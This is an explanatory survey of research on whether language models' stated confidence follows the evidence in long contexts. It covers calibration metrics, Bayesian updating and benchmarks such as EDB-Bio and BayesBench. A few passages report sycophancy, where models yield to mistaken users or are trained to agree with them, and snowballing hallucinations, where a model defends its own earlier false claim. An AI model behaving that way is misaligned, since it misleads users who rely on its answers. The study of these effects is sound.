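# Does a language model's stated confidence follow the evidence in a long context?

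## Stated confidence, evidence and how to compare them

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can also state how sure it is of an answer, as a percentage or in words like "very likely". Researchers call this verbalized or stated confidence. People use it to decide which answers to check by hand, which to pass to a stronger model and which to act on.

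When a model answers a trivia question, its stated confidence has little to rest on except what the model learned in training. A long context can give it much more evidence. The context is everything the model has in view when it answers (instructions, documents, the conversation so far, its own earlier output), and it can hold a whole case file or the results of hours of searching. A reader would then want the stated confidence to rise when the file contains strong evidence for the answer and fall when it contains strong evidence against it. Testing this requires a way to get the model's stated confidence, a way to score it, and some idea of how far a given piece of evidence should move it.

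### Getting a confidence figure out of a model

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for a whole number from 0 to 100 with each multiple-choice answer, and explained that 100 means complete certainty and 25 a random guess among four options. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tried several versions of the request. Models gave a number with the answer in one version, gave it only when asked afterwards in another, and listed up to four guesses with a probability for each in a third. It also let models choose a verbal grade, from "almost certain" down to "almost no chance", and converted the grades to numbers using a survey of how 123 people interpret such phrases.

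Token-based confidence can be measured without asking the model how confident it is. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write. A researcher with access can read those probabilities, though many companies don't release them. If the model puts 0.8 on "(B)" in a multiple-choice question, its confidence in B is 0.8. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, stressed that the model has to see the lettered options first, since otherwise the probability spreads over "Washington", "George Washington" and every other phrasing of the same answer. A deeper worry is that token probabilities measure how well a word fits its surroundings, and every word can fit in a false sentence. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "chocolate milk comes from brown cows".

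Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(True), which works for free-form answers. They showed the model a question with a proposed answer, often one the model itself had just produced, asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false, and measured the probability the model gave to "(A)". Later researchers who cannot see token probabilities use the name more loosely. They fix the answer first, then ask the model about it in a separate call, and use the number it writes.

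One can also put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and count how often the answers match. If four of five samples agree with the original answer, the confidence is 80%. This costs extra calls, and it has an obvious weakness: a model that has absorbed a falsehood will repeat it five times out of five. (Signals inside the network are a further source, and a later section deals with them.)

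### Scoring the figure

Calibration means that confidence agrees with frequency. Of all the claims to which a calibrated model gives 70%, about 70% are true. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

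Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on 60 answers and gets 75% of them right, then gives 60% on another 40 and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, where zero is perfect. ECE depends somewhat on how one groups the answers, which is a reason to report the Brier score as well. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually hold. For conversations, researchers can compute either measure turn by turn.

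A model can be well calibrated overall even if its stated confidence doesn't follow the evidence. Suppose a model writes "70%" after every answer and gets 70% of them right. Its ECE is 0, yet it states the same confidence for an answer backed by ten solid documents as for an answer backed by none. Now suppose a second model with the same accuracy states 95% on half the items and is right on 95% of those, and states 45% on the rest and is right on 45%. Its ECE is also 0, but the Brier score separates the two models, at 0.21 for the first and about 0.15 for the second.

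AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the difference more directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 when the stated confidence is always 70%, and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Researchers call this ability to separate right from wrong answers discrimination, as opposed to calibration.

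This also happens in practice. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through a set of school arithmetic problems. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. That gives an excellent ECE of 0.064, but the stated confidence couldn't help a user decide which answers to check.

Confidence can also follow the evidence while being poorly calibrated. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short patient histories in which the signs pointed strongly, weakly or not at all to Alzheimer-type decline or to the cognitive effects of depression. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on the 108 trials that had a right answer, but its average confidence was about 79%, which is about 21 points too low for good calibration. Its confidence still varied with the strength and completeness of the evidence. The study is a small pilot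 on invented cases, but it shows that we can test whether confidence tracks the evidence even when a model makes no errors and AUROC is therefore undefined.

A model's stated confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones without depending on the documents in the context, because the model may have been able to answer without them. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, address this problem by asking for a probability before giving the model any evidence, and then again at every amount of evidence up to sixteen experimental results. They study how the probability changes from one amount to the next, which requires a unit of change.

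### How evidence adds up

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing changes in confidence. A rise from 50% to 59% is a mild shift, but a rise from 90% to 99% cuts the chance of being wrong by a factor of ten. Odds reflect this difference better. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, since the claim is four times as likely to be true as false.

The strength of a piece of evidence is measured by its Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the updated odds. Because adding is easier than multiplying, Igoe and colleagues report changes in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds changed. A tenfold increase in the odds is 10 decibans, a doubling is about 3, and evidence against the hypothesis has a negative value.

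In a hypothetical case, an investigator wants to know whether a leaking valve caused a chemical spill, and starts at 50%. The file includes a maintenance log with a kind of entry found in 80% of cases with a leak and 20% of cases without one, a Bayes factor of 4. A witness remembers a smell, which happens in 60% of cases with a leak and 30% without, a factor of 2. A pressure reading looks normal, which happens in 20% of cases with a leak and 60% without, a factor of 1/3. We assume that the three items are independent once we know whether the valve leaked.

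| Item | Bayes factor | Decibans | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Maintenance log | 4 | +6.0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Witness | 2 | +3.0 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Pressure reading | 1/3 | −4.8 | 2.67 to 1 | 73% |

If an investigator reads the pressure report first, their confidence drops to 25%, rises to 57% with the log and ends at the same 73% with the witness. The final figure is the same because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

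Suppose the file also has an email quoting the maintenance log. Given the log, the email is equally likely whether or not the valve leaked, so its Bayes factor is 1 and the odds should stay the same. An investigator who mistakes it for a second log entry multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 10.67 to 1, or 91%. This error is easy to make in a long file, where a summary, a letter and a set of minutes may all repeat the same fact.

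From this arithmetic come four requirements that confidence has to meet if it follows the evidence:

1. Stronger evidence moves it more.
2. Irrelevant text does not move it.
3. The order of the evidence makes no difference to where it ends up.
4. The same evidence does not count twice.

None of the four requires the starting confidence to be right. Two readers can start at 20% and 60% and still both move by 6 decibans after reading the log. Most can also be checked without knowing whether the hypothesis is true, which helps because for many real questions nobody knows. For example, an experimenter can shuffle the documents or insert an unrelated page and see whether the stated confidence changes.

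No one can look up the Bayes factor of a document outside constructed examples, so researchers either build evidence with known probabilities or estimate afterwards, over many cases, how much evidence a confidence shift of a given size represented. Order can carry information when somebody chose it, as when a lawyer puts the weakest exhibit last, so a fair test shuffles the evidence at random. Repetition adds evidence when it is independent, as when a second laboratory gets the same result, but not when a second newspaper prints the same press release.

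The hardest case is the model's own earlier output. An answer that a model wrote ten turns ago rests on documents that are still in the context, so rereading or restating it should not change the model's confidence, as with the email. But a model that does a calculation it had skipped may have good reason to revise its stated confidence, even without a new document.

### The baseline on single short questions

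Most of what researchers know about stated confidence comes from short questions without documents. Such questions can't test the four requirements, but they do show whether stated confidence carries any information. If it carried none, there would be little point in testing the requirements.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that token probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, and calibration improved with size. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. After further training on human preferences, the step that turns a raw model into an assistant, the token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, although a single rescaling largely corrected them. The group also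 trained models to predict whether they would know an answer, and the predicted probability rose when the context contained a relevant source. This was an early hint that some measure of confidence can respond to what a model reads.

Tian and colleagues then found that asking assistants such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 to state their confidence as a number often gave better calibration than using the model's own answer probabilities, which they estimated from ten samples. The stated number often halved the ECE. On trivia questions, for example, ChatGPT's ECE fell from 0.140 to 0.068. After rescaling both signals, they found almost the same Brier score on those questions (0.142 for the probabilities and 0.138 for the stated number), so the gain was mostly in calibration, and the stated number was not much better at telling good answers from bad.

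Xiong and colleagues reported less encouraging results. The confidence scores they got from five models clustered between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, and they suspected that the models were imitating how people express confidence. Average AUROC ranged from 51.3% for GPT-3 to 62.7% for GPT-4, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement among samples seemed to work better. With GPT-3.5, it gave an average AUROC of 73.0% using five samples, compared with 56.4% for confidence stated after step-by-step reasoning. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that a model's stated percentage carried little information about whether its answer was correct.

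Later evidence goes against that view for the large models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three signals on the same 99 trivia questions. Here P(True) is the looser kind, a number requested in a second call. The table gives the AUROC.

| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
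| P(True) | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three further samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Stated confidence now does better than agreement between samples, the reverse of the ranking in 2023. The set-up may explain part of this change, because three samples allow only four possible agreement scores and the questions were trivia, whereas sampling had helped most on arithmetic. But shared errors also contributed. All three extra samples gave the same wrong answer as the model in four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Sonnet's eight.

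Those error counts also make the exact values uncertain. The 0.956 is based on only nine mistakes, and one more made at top confidence could lower it to below 0.90. The figure also depends on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence in different but equivalent ways, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% confidence threshold. An experiment testing whether evidence affects stated confidence has to find an effect larger than this.

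*ConfidenceBench* is a harder test and covers more models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 private questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score of the fifteen models, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models scored above 0.1875, which is worse than guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

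That last comparison is harsher than it looks, because a guesser who is nearly always wrong and states low confidence easily gets a low Brier score. A fairer baseline is the score each model would have got by stating its own overall accuracy every time. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, beats that baseline (0.191 against 0.220), so its stated confidence does carry information. Gemini 2.5 Pro only matches its baseline, Claude Sonnet 4 does slightly worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does much worse (0.367 against 0.247).

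The old pessimism about stated confidence still holds for small models. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave seven freely downloadable models 524 trivia questions and simply asked for a percentage as their confidence. On average, the models gave 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, and two of them never went below 50%. Rescaling can't make these numbers informative, because they hardly vary. Small size isn't the whole explanation, because *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports much the same for five models answering questions about tables. Only Gemini's numbers separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.812), while the other models' average confidence was between 95% and 99%.

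*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could solve each item in six sets of problems. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which items were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. Knowing which of two models was more confident on an item barely helped predict which would do better on it. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found that models predicted their own knowledge slightly better than another model's, but only after training them to make such predictions. A graded number given after an answer may also hold more information than a yes or no. Still, if Moran and Whiting are right, much of the information in a model's stated confidence on short questions comes from how hard the question looks. That is of little use with a long file, where the question stays the same throughout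 and only the evidence changes.

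## Three accounts of what moves a model's confidence

Researchers have three main explanations for why a model's confidence changes partway through a long file. The evidence account is that the model has inferred something from what it read. The self-conditioning account is that the model's own earlier words push its confidence up, because it treats them like any other text. The separate-report account is that habits of wording and format produce the stated confidence, which need not match anything the model has registered internally. The names are shorthand, and many researchers accept parts of more than one account.

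### Confidence follows evidence

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued that a language model learns to weigh evidence by training to predict text, without being explicitly taught to, because a document usually keeps to one subject and one form. A model predicts the next sentence of a biography better if it has inferred from the earlier sentences that the text is a biography. They call the hidden property that holds a document together its concept.

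They wanted to explain in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the highest probability on "Polish", although "a physicist" would also be true. On their account the model is averaging over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

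The learning happens in the last term. Suppose the Einstein example is ten times as probable in a text that pairs names with nationalities as in one that pairs names with occupations, and the same goes for the Gandhi example. Each has a Bayes factor of 10, so together they multiply the odds on nationalities by 100, which is 20 decibans. Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples every concept except the right one drops out of the sum. The prompt's format is odd, because ordinary documents don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, and the proof requires each example to give more information about the concept than this odd format takes away. It also assumes that the model has fitted its training text perfectly and that a fairly simple random process generated that text.

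The group then trained small models on artificial documents built this way. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and larger models did better even when they were no better at predicting the training text. Accuracy also depended on the order of the examples, which the theorem doesn't explain because it applies in the limit of very many examples.

A case file also has a hidden cause. In the valve example, the maintenance log makes it more probable that a leak explains all the other documents, so a model that infers hidden causes should give more probability to sentences that fit a leak. For its stated confidence to follow the evidence, those sentences must include statements of higher confidence in a leak. This is plausible, since confident verdicts in human writing tend to come after strong evidence, but it is a further assumption. Xie and colleagues' proof covers only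 next-token prediction.

Early support for that step came from Kadavath and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own knowledge. Although the training used only bare questions, the models' predictions also responded sensibly to hints, including misleading ones, in mathematical problems. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, lists several Bayesian readings developed since 2021, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the idea from toy settings to large models. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) found that larger models' token probabilities follow Bayes' rule more closely, although every model they tested updated too little.

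The account also suggests that models accused of bias may be responding to objections and repetition as they learned to from their training text, even in experiments where these cues carry no information. In human writing, a person who objects often knows something, and a fact that several documents repeat often has several sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue similarly in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* about models that give in to a mistaken user, though they think these models give the user's word too much weight.

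Not everyone accepts that in-context learning is Bayesian. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier findings as mixed. Models given a long run of coin flips updated much as Bayes' rule requires, but studies in more realistic settings mostly found that they did not.

### Confidence feeds on itself

According to the self-conditioning account, much of this mechanism is right, but a model that predicts other people's text well makes a specific mistake when it reads its own.

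*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the mistake with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances. A model learns by watching an expert who has been told where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model correctly learns that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens. Then the model has to play without being told where the prize is. It has no information, so it rightly chooses at random, and it picks box 1. But if it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, just as it would have been certain about box 2 if it had picked that instead.

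In symbols, let θ be the position of the prize, a the box opened and o what is found inside. The two updates are:

- Someone who knew θ chose a: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- The model chose a without knowing θ: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The "do" marks the choice as the model's own intervention, so the term P(a | θ), which is the evidence in the choice itself, disappears. The model can still learn from the box's contents, but not from the fact that it opened the box.

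Suppose a model has reached 73% for a leak in the valve and writes "The valve leaked," and that writers in its training text say this in 90% of cases with a leak and 10% of cases without one. The sentence would have a Bayes factor of 9 if it came from an investigator who had inspected the valve independently, and would raise the odds from 2.67 to 1 to 24 to 1, or 96%. It should have a factor of 1 if it came from the model itself, like the email that quoted the log. A model that treats its own sentence like the investigator's goes from 73% to 96% without reading anything new.

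Ortega and colleagues state the argument's main limit. If the model can see everything the expert saw, its own choice gives it no new information, and the mistake disappears. Self-conditioning should therefore do the most harm when the file lacks enough evidence to answer the question, and little when the file has enough.

Whether the model can tell its own words from others' also matters. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues noted that their models had no way to do this. Today's chat models receive markers that separate their turns from the user's, so they could learn to discount their own statements. Further training may teach them to do so. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), training a model further on its own outputs reduced the mistake in a game about guessing a padlock's code.

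The best-known early demonstration in language models is *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that a model can't work out in a single step, such as whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, and ChatGPT about 98%. The rest of the reply then has to support that first word to be coherent. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and gave 13 × 745 as a factorization, but in a new conversation it answered that 13 was not a factor. Over three sets of 500 questions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when they were presented separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

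These figures don't measure confidence directly, because Zhang and colleagues counted false claims and did not ask for probabilities. Every number in the prime-number set was prime, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have rejected its own false factors. The early commitment was partly due to the format, since errors on the prime numbers fell to 10% or less when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first. Current models that reason before answering have less reason to commit in the first word, though Zhang and colleagues also saw early mistakes in the reasoning lead to later ones.

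Training can strengthen the effect in two ways. Zhang et al. attribute it to the basic training objective, which rewards text that is consistent with what came before. Shapira et al. report that many researchers think later training on human ratings rewards agreement with the user. A model could then build on the user's opinion as well as its own, since each reply that agrees with the user becomes part of the context for the next. He et al. use the term "belief entrenchment" for the broader pattern in which a model tends to update in the direction it already leans, whatever the new evidence.

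### Stated confidence is a separate report

On the separate-report account, a model's stated confidence may not express its internal state, as the previous two accounts assume it does. Reading the file changes that state, which then produces an answer. When someone asks for a confidence figure, the model makes a new prediction about which number is most likely to follow the question, the answer and the scale. The internal state can influence that prediction, but so can the numbers people usually write and the wording of the request.

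Models do favour certain numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on the usual 0–100 scale and found that each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "100" on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. On a 0–20 scale, every model's figures separated right from wrong answers better, relative to its skill at the task. When the lowest permitted number was 60, the models' figures still clustered near the top of the scale. However, GPT-5.2's figures had an AUROC of 0.88 on the 0–100 scale, so a model's stated confidence can be informative even if it mostly uses a few numbers.

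The near-constant stated confidence that Cacioli found in small models on trivia also appears in other tasks. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes a model with 2 billion parameters answering questions about images of varying quality. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even when poor light cut its accuracy to 22%. To explain such cases, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that small open models contain usable information about their own accuracy but don't use it when stating their confidence, because the accuracy signal and the stated number depend on nearly unrelated internal patterns.

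Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues instead that stated confidence reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer. He had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later he showed each model its answer and had it choose between giving that answer to a fictitious user and saying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token-based confidence showed no reliable gap between the two predictions.

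Stated confidence could predict a model's choice to answer or withhold better than it predicts correctness, even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. If the model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, the number will predict the choice perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. To address this, Kumaran took data from four models that answer without reasoning first and removed the part of stated confidence that token-based confidence could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This is good evidence that stated confidence reflects something besides an estimate of correctness. Token-based confidence is less clearly the better guide in reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran also used short questions, so readiness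 to commit might still rise and fall with the evidence in a long file.

His other work rules out the simplest version of this account, in which the model makes up a number when asked. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that models form a confidence signal just after the answer, before any request for a number, and that this signal contains information that token probabilities lack. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) takes the middle position that stated and token-based confidence each reflect only part of a richer internal state.

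### What each account predicts

The table shows what should happen to stated confidence in six tests. A placebo turn is an extra exchange with no relevant information. An internal probe is a simple statistical model that researchers train to estimate a quantity, such as the chance that an answer is right, from the network's internal activity.

| Test | Evidence account | Self-conditioning account | Separate-report account |
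|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo turn | No change | Rises if the model restates its answer, otherwise no change | No change, or a shift that depends on the wording |
| Reordered file | Same final figure | Early items win if the model comments as it reads, otherwise little change | Same habitual figure |
| Visible earlier answer | No change, unless the answer includes new reasoning | Rises, even if the answer is wrong | Rises if the figure reports commitment, flat if it is a habit |
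| Longer context | Depends on what the added text says | Rises with the amount of the model's own text | Stays near its usual value, even if accuracy falls |
| User's objection | Falls by what the user's word is worth | Holds if the model's own answer dominates, gives way if training for agreement does | The wording may soften without any internal change |
| Internal probe | Probe and figure both follow the evidence | Probe and figure both rise without new evidence | Probe follows the evidence, figure does not |

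Stated confidence that stays the same through placebo turns, reordering and repetition is weak support for the evidence account. A model that writes "95%" whatever the context contains will also pass those tests, and will fail only the requirement that stronger evidence should move its confidence more. An experimenter who finds no change therefore has to show that the same model's stated confidence does move when the evidence changes.

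A rise in stated confidence after a visible earlier answer fits self-conditioning, but it also fits Kumaran's view, since a model may be more inclined to stick to its own answer when it can see it. If a probe's estimate of correctness rises along with stated confidence, the model has taken its own answer as evidence. If only stated confidence rises, the change is in the report. Another check is to attribute the same answer to someone else. On Ortega and colleagues' argument, this should affect confidence as much as the model's own answer does, because the model's mistake is to treat the two alike. A larger effect from its own answer would point to training for consistency.

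If a probe's reading matches the confidence the model states, that is evidence against the separate-report account. It doesn't distinguish between the other two accounts, because both predict a match. To tell those two apart, an experimenter has to hold the documents fixed and vary only what the model has already said.

Of the six, the user's objection does the least to distinguish the three accounts, because all of them allow confidence to fall. Self-conditioning is especially hard to refute here, since its supporters can attribute steady confidence to the model's earlier answer and a drop to its training to agree. Varying who objects and what reasons they give makes the test more informative. On the evidence account, an expert with a measurement should change the model's stated confidence much more than a user who only repeats "I don't think so".

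## Whether stronger evidence moves confidence by the right amount

In the most direct test so far, a model receives experimental results one at a time and states a probability after each. Igoe and colleagues built this test, EDB-Bio, from published biology data. Each of its 96,000 hypotheses, half of which are true, claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a cancer cell line, that a cancer cell line needs a certain gene to grow, or that a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a given direction. For each hypothesis, the researchers withhold the experiment that tested it directly and use its outcome to score the model's answer. They show the model up to sixteen results from other experiments, such as tests of the same drug on other cells, with some irrelevant results mixed in.

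One hypothesis is that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. The file contains one result in which the drug clearly raised the gene's activity in another cell line, one in which the drug raised it very slightly in a third, and five results for other drugs. After reasoning through the file, a model put its confidence in the hypothesis at 20%. It was reasonable to go below 50%, but the model gave the slight rise too much weight. It counted that result as a second sign that the drug raises the gene's activity, although the benchmark's own threshold classes it as inconclusive.

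### Which way confidence moves

Igoe and colleagues tested seven models on 256 hypotheses in each field. On average, all seven models' probabilities rose after supporting results, fell after opposing ones and hardly changed after inconclusive ones. By the sixteenth result, every model assigned the truth a higher probability than it had at the start. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two commercial models in the test, the gain on the gene-growth questions was too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Opus 5 moved least overall, shifting an average of 1.39 decibans toward the truth after sixteen results, equivalent to a move from 50% to 58%.

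The models were worse at telling relevant results from loosely related ones. Biologists had ranked the kinds of evidence by how closely they bear on a hypothesis, and the size of a model's updates followed this ranking only weakly. The highest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.37, came from a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained on the task. Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to a summary of a drug's effect on all genes than to measurements of the gene in question. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the biologists' ranking may partly explain the weak correlations, since every model departed from it in the same way on genetic variants.

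Imran and colleagues tested direction by comparing each model with its own probabilities, so they didn't need to know what is true. In one category, novelists, they measured the probability a model gave to "Jane Austen" and to "William Shakespeare" as somebody's favourite author, and then to a remark about liking social observers after each name. They used Bayes' rule to predict from these probabilities how far the remark should shift the odds between the two names, and compared the prediction with the actual shift.

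Over 6,460 such comparisons, the actual and expected shifts went in the same direction between 64% and 76% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The group's main measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the correlation between the two shifts. It was 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and it rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). An earlier test by other researchers found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that its scoring penalized the larger model for giving more extreme probabilities. Their own result covers only models that had not yet been trained as assistants.

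### How far it moves

The size of an update is harder to check than its direction. Igoe and colleagues don't have known Bayes factors, so they judge size from outcomes. They measure every update a model makes in decibans and sort the updates into five groups, from most negative to most positive. They count how often the hypothesis turned out to be true in each group, then compare those odds with the odds after near-zero updates that started from a similar probability. If the updates in a group average 6 decibans, the odds in that group should be 6 decibans higher than after the near-zero updates.

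If the line through the groups has a slope of 1, the updates are the right size. A slope below 1 means they are too large, and a slope above 1 means they are too small. With a slope of 0.5, a model that raised its confidence from 50% to 80% should have raised it only to about 67%.

Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, had the lowest, 0.13, when it answered without reasoning first. Its updates were about eight times too large, so where the evidence justified a move from 50% to 56%, it went to 86%. One of the Ibis0 models, which the group trained from Qwen3, had the highest slope, 0.89, and the only one whose margin of error includes 1. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between these two.

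Some of this overreaction comes from the method. A model that writes out a probability may give a slightly different one each time, and the group took only one answer at each stage. Random variation unrelated to the truth then counts as an update, which pulls the slope toward zero. Noise can't explain all of the overreaction, because another version of Ibis0 always gives exactly the same number for the same file and still has a slope of 0.41. The slope of 0.89 shows that the other model moved by about the right amount when it changed its number, but it repeated its previous number 68% of the time, and the slope leaves those steps out.

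The models' overall scores look poor for a different reason: they set the probability of a hypothesis being true too low. For example, they might give 20% to a group of hypotheses of which 40% are true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores of 0.277 and 0.288 were worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident because of these low probabilities, although the word usually suggests hedging toward 50%.

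The models may give low probabilities because they expect few hypotheses to be true, which would be reasonable for the original data. Only about 9% of the drug measurements and 10% of the gene-growth measurements in that data are positive, but the researchers selected hypotheses so that half were true. Claude Opus 5 did much better on genetic variants, which come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings, with a Brier score of 0.202 compared with 0.338 for drugs and 0.292 for gene growth. Expectations about base rates probably don't fully explain the low probabilities, since telling models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse. These expectations largely don't affect the slope, because it compares only updates that began from similar probabilities.

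Imran and colleagues also report slopes below 1, but with the opposite meaning. They plot the actual update against the expected one, so a slope below 1 means the model updated too little. For the ten models they list, the slopes ranged from 0.295 to 0.482, which is less than half the update the model's own probabilities implied.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Imran and colleagues studied raw models through token probabilities and used the model's own figures as the standard, while Igoe and colleagues studied mainly assistants through stated numbers and used real outcomes. Random error in the variable on the horizontal axis also flattens a slope, which is another reason for caution. Error looks like overreaction in EDB-Bio, where that variable is the model's update, and like underreaction in Imran and colleagues' plots, where it is the expected update. Imran and colleagues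 suspect that their low slopes have to do with the remarks being far less probable per word than the names.

A coin gives a cleaner standard because the right answer is known. Someone who has no idea how biased a coin is, and has seen h heads in t tosses, should give heads a probability of (h + 1)/(t + 2) on the next toss. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters the results of a hundred tosses, one per turn, and recorded the probability each model gave to "heads" after each toss. The models usually moved in the right direction, and larger ones distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases. But small models tended to stay too close to 0.5, and larger ones often went close to 0 or 1 for coins that landed heads 25% or 75% of the time.

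The wording of the question may exaggerate the large models' error. The models had to predict the next toss, and the best prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. A model that answers this way will put nearly all its probability on "heads" even if it hasn't overestimated the coin's bias.

Two other tasks in *BayesBench* suggest that the wording is only part of the problem. In one, the model saw fifty film ratings with the titles removed and had to work out which of four types of viewer had given them, then predict that viewer's rating of another film. From the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to the 70-billion-parameter one, the distance from the Bayesian answer on the type of viewer fell from 61 to 45, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 100 the worst possible. The distance on the predicted rating grew from 28 to 53. Some distance was inevitable because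 the Bayesian calculation used more information than the models had, but that doesn't explain why the distance on the rating grew. In the other task, models judged how quickly a patient needed care. Even when the patient described the symptoms plainly, models rated between 54% and 95% of the "urgent" cases as emergencies.

### When someone supplies the probabilities

A forecaster in EDB-Bio has to judge how strong each result is and then calculate what follows from it. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, designed a task that leaves only the calculation. They invented families of proteins and experiments to tell them apart. The prompt gives each family's starting probability and the distributions needed to calculate how probable each result is for each family. The model chooses experiments, sees the results and states a probability for every family. In a second task,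 the model plays twenty questions and guesses an animal. The standard there comes from the model's own judgement of how well each animal fits each answer.

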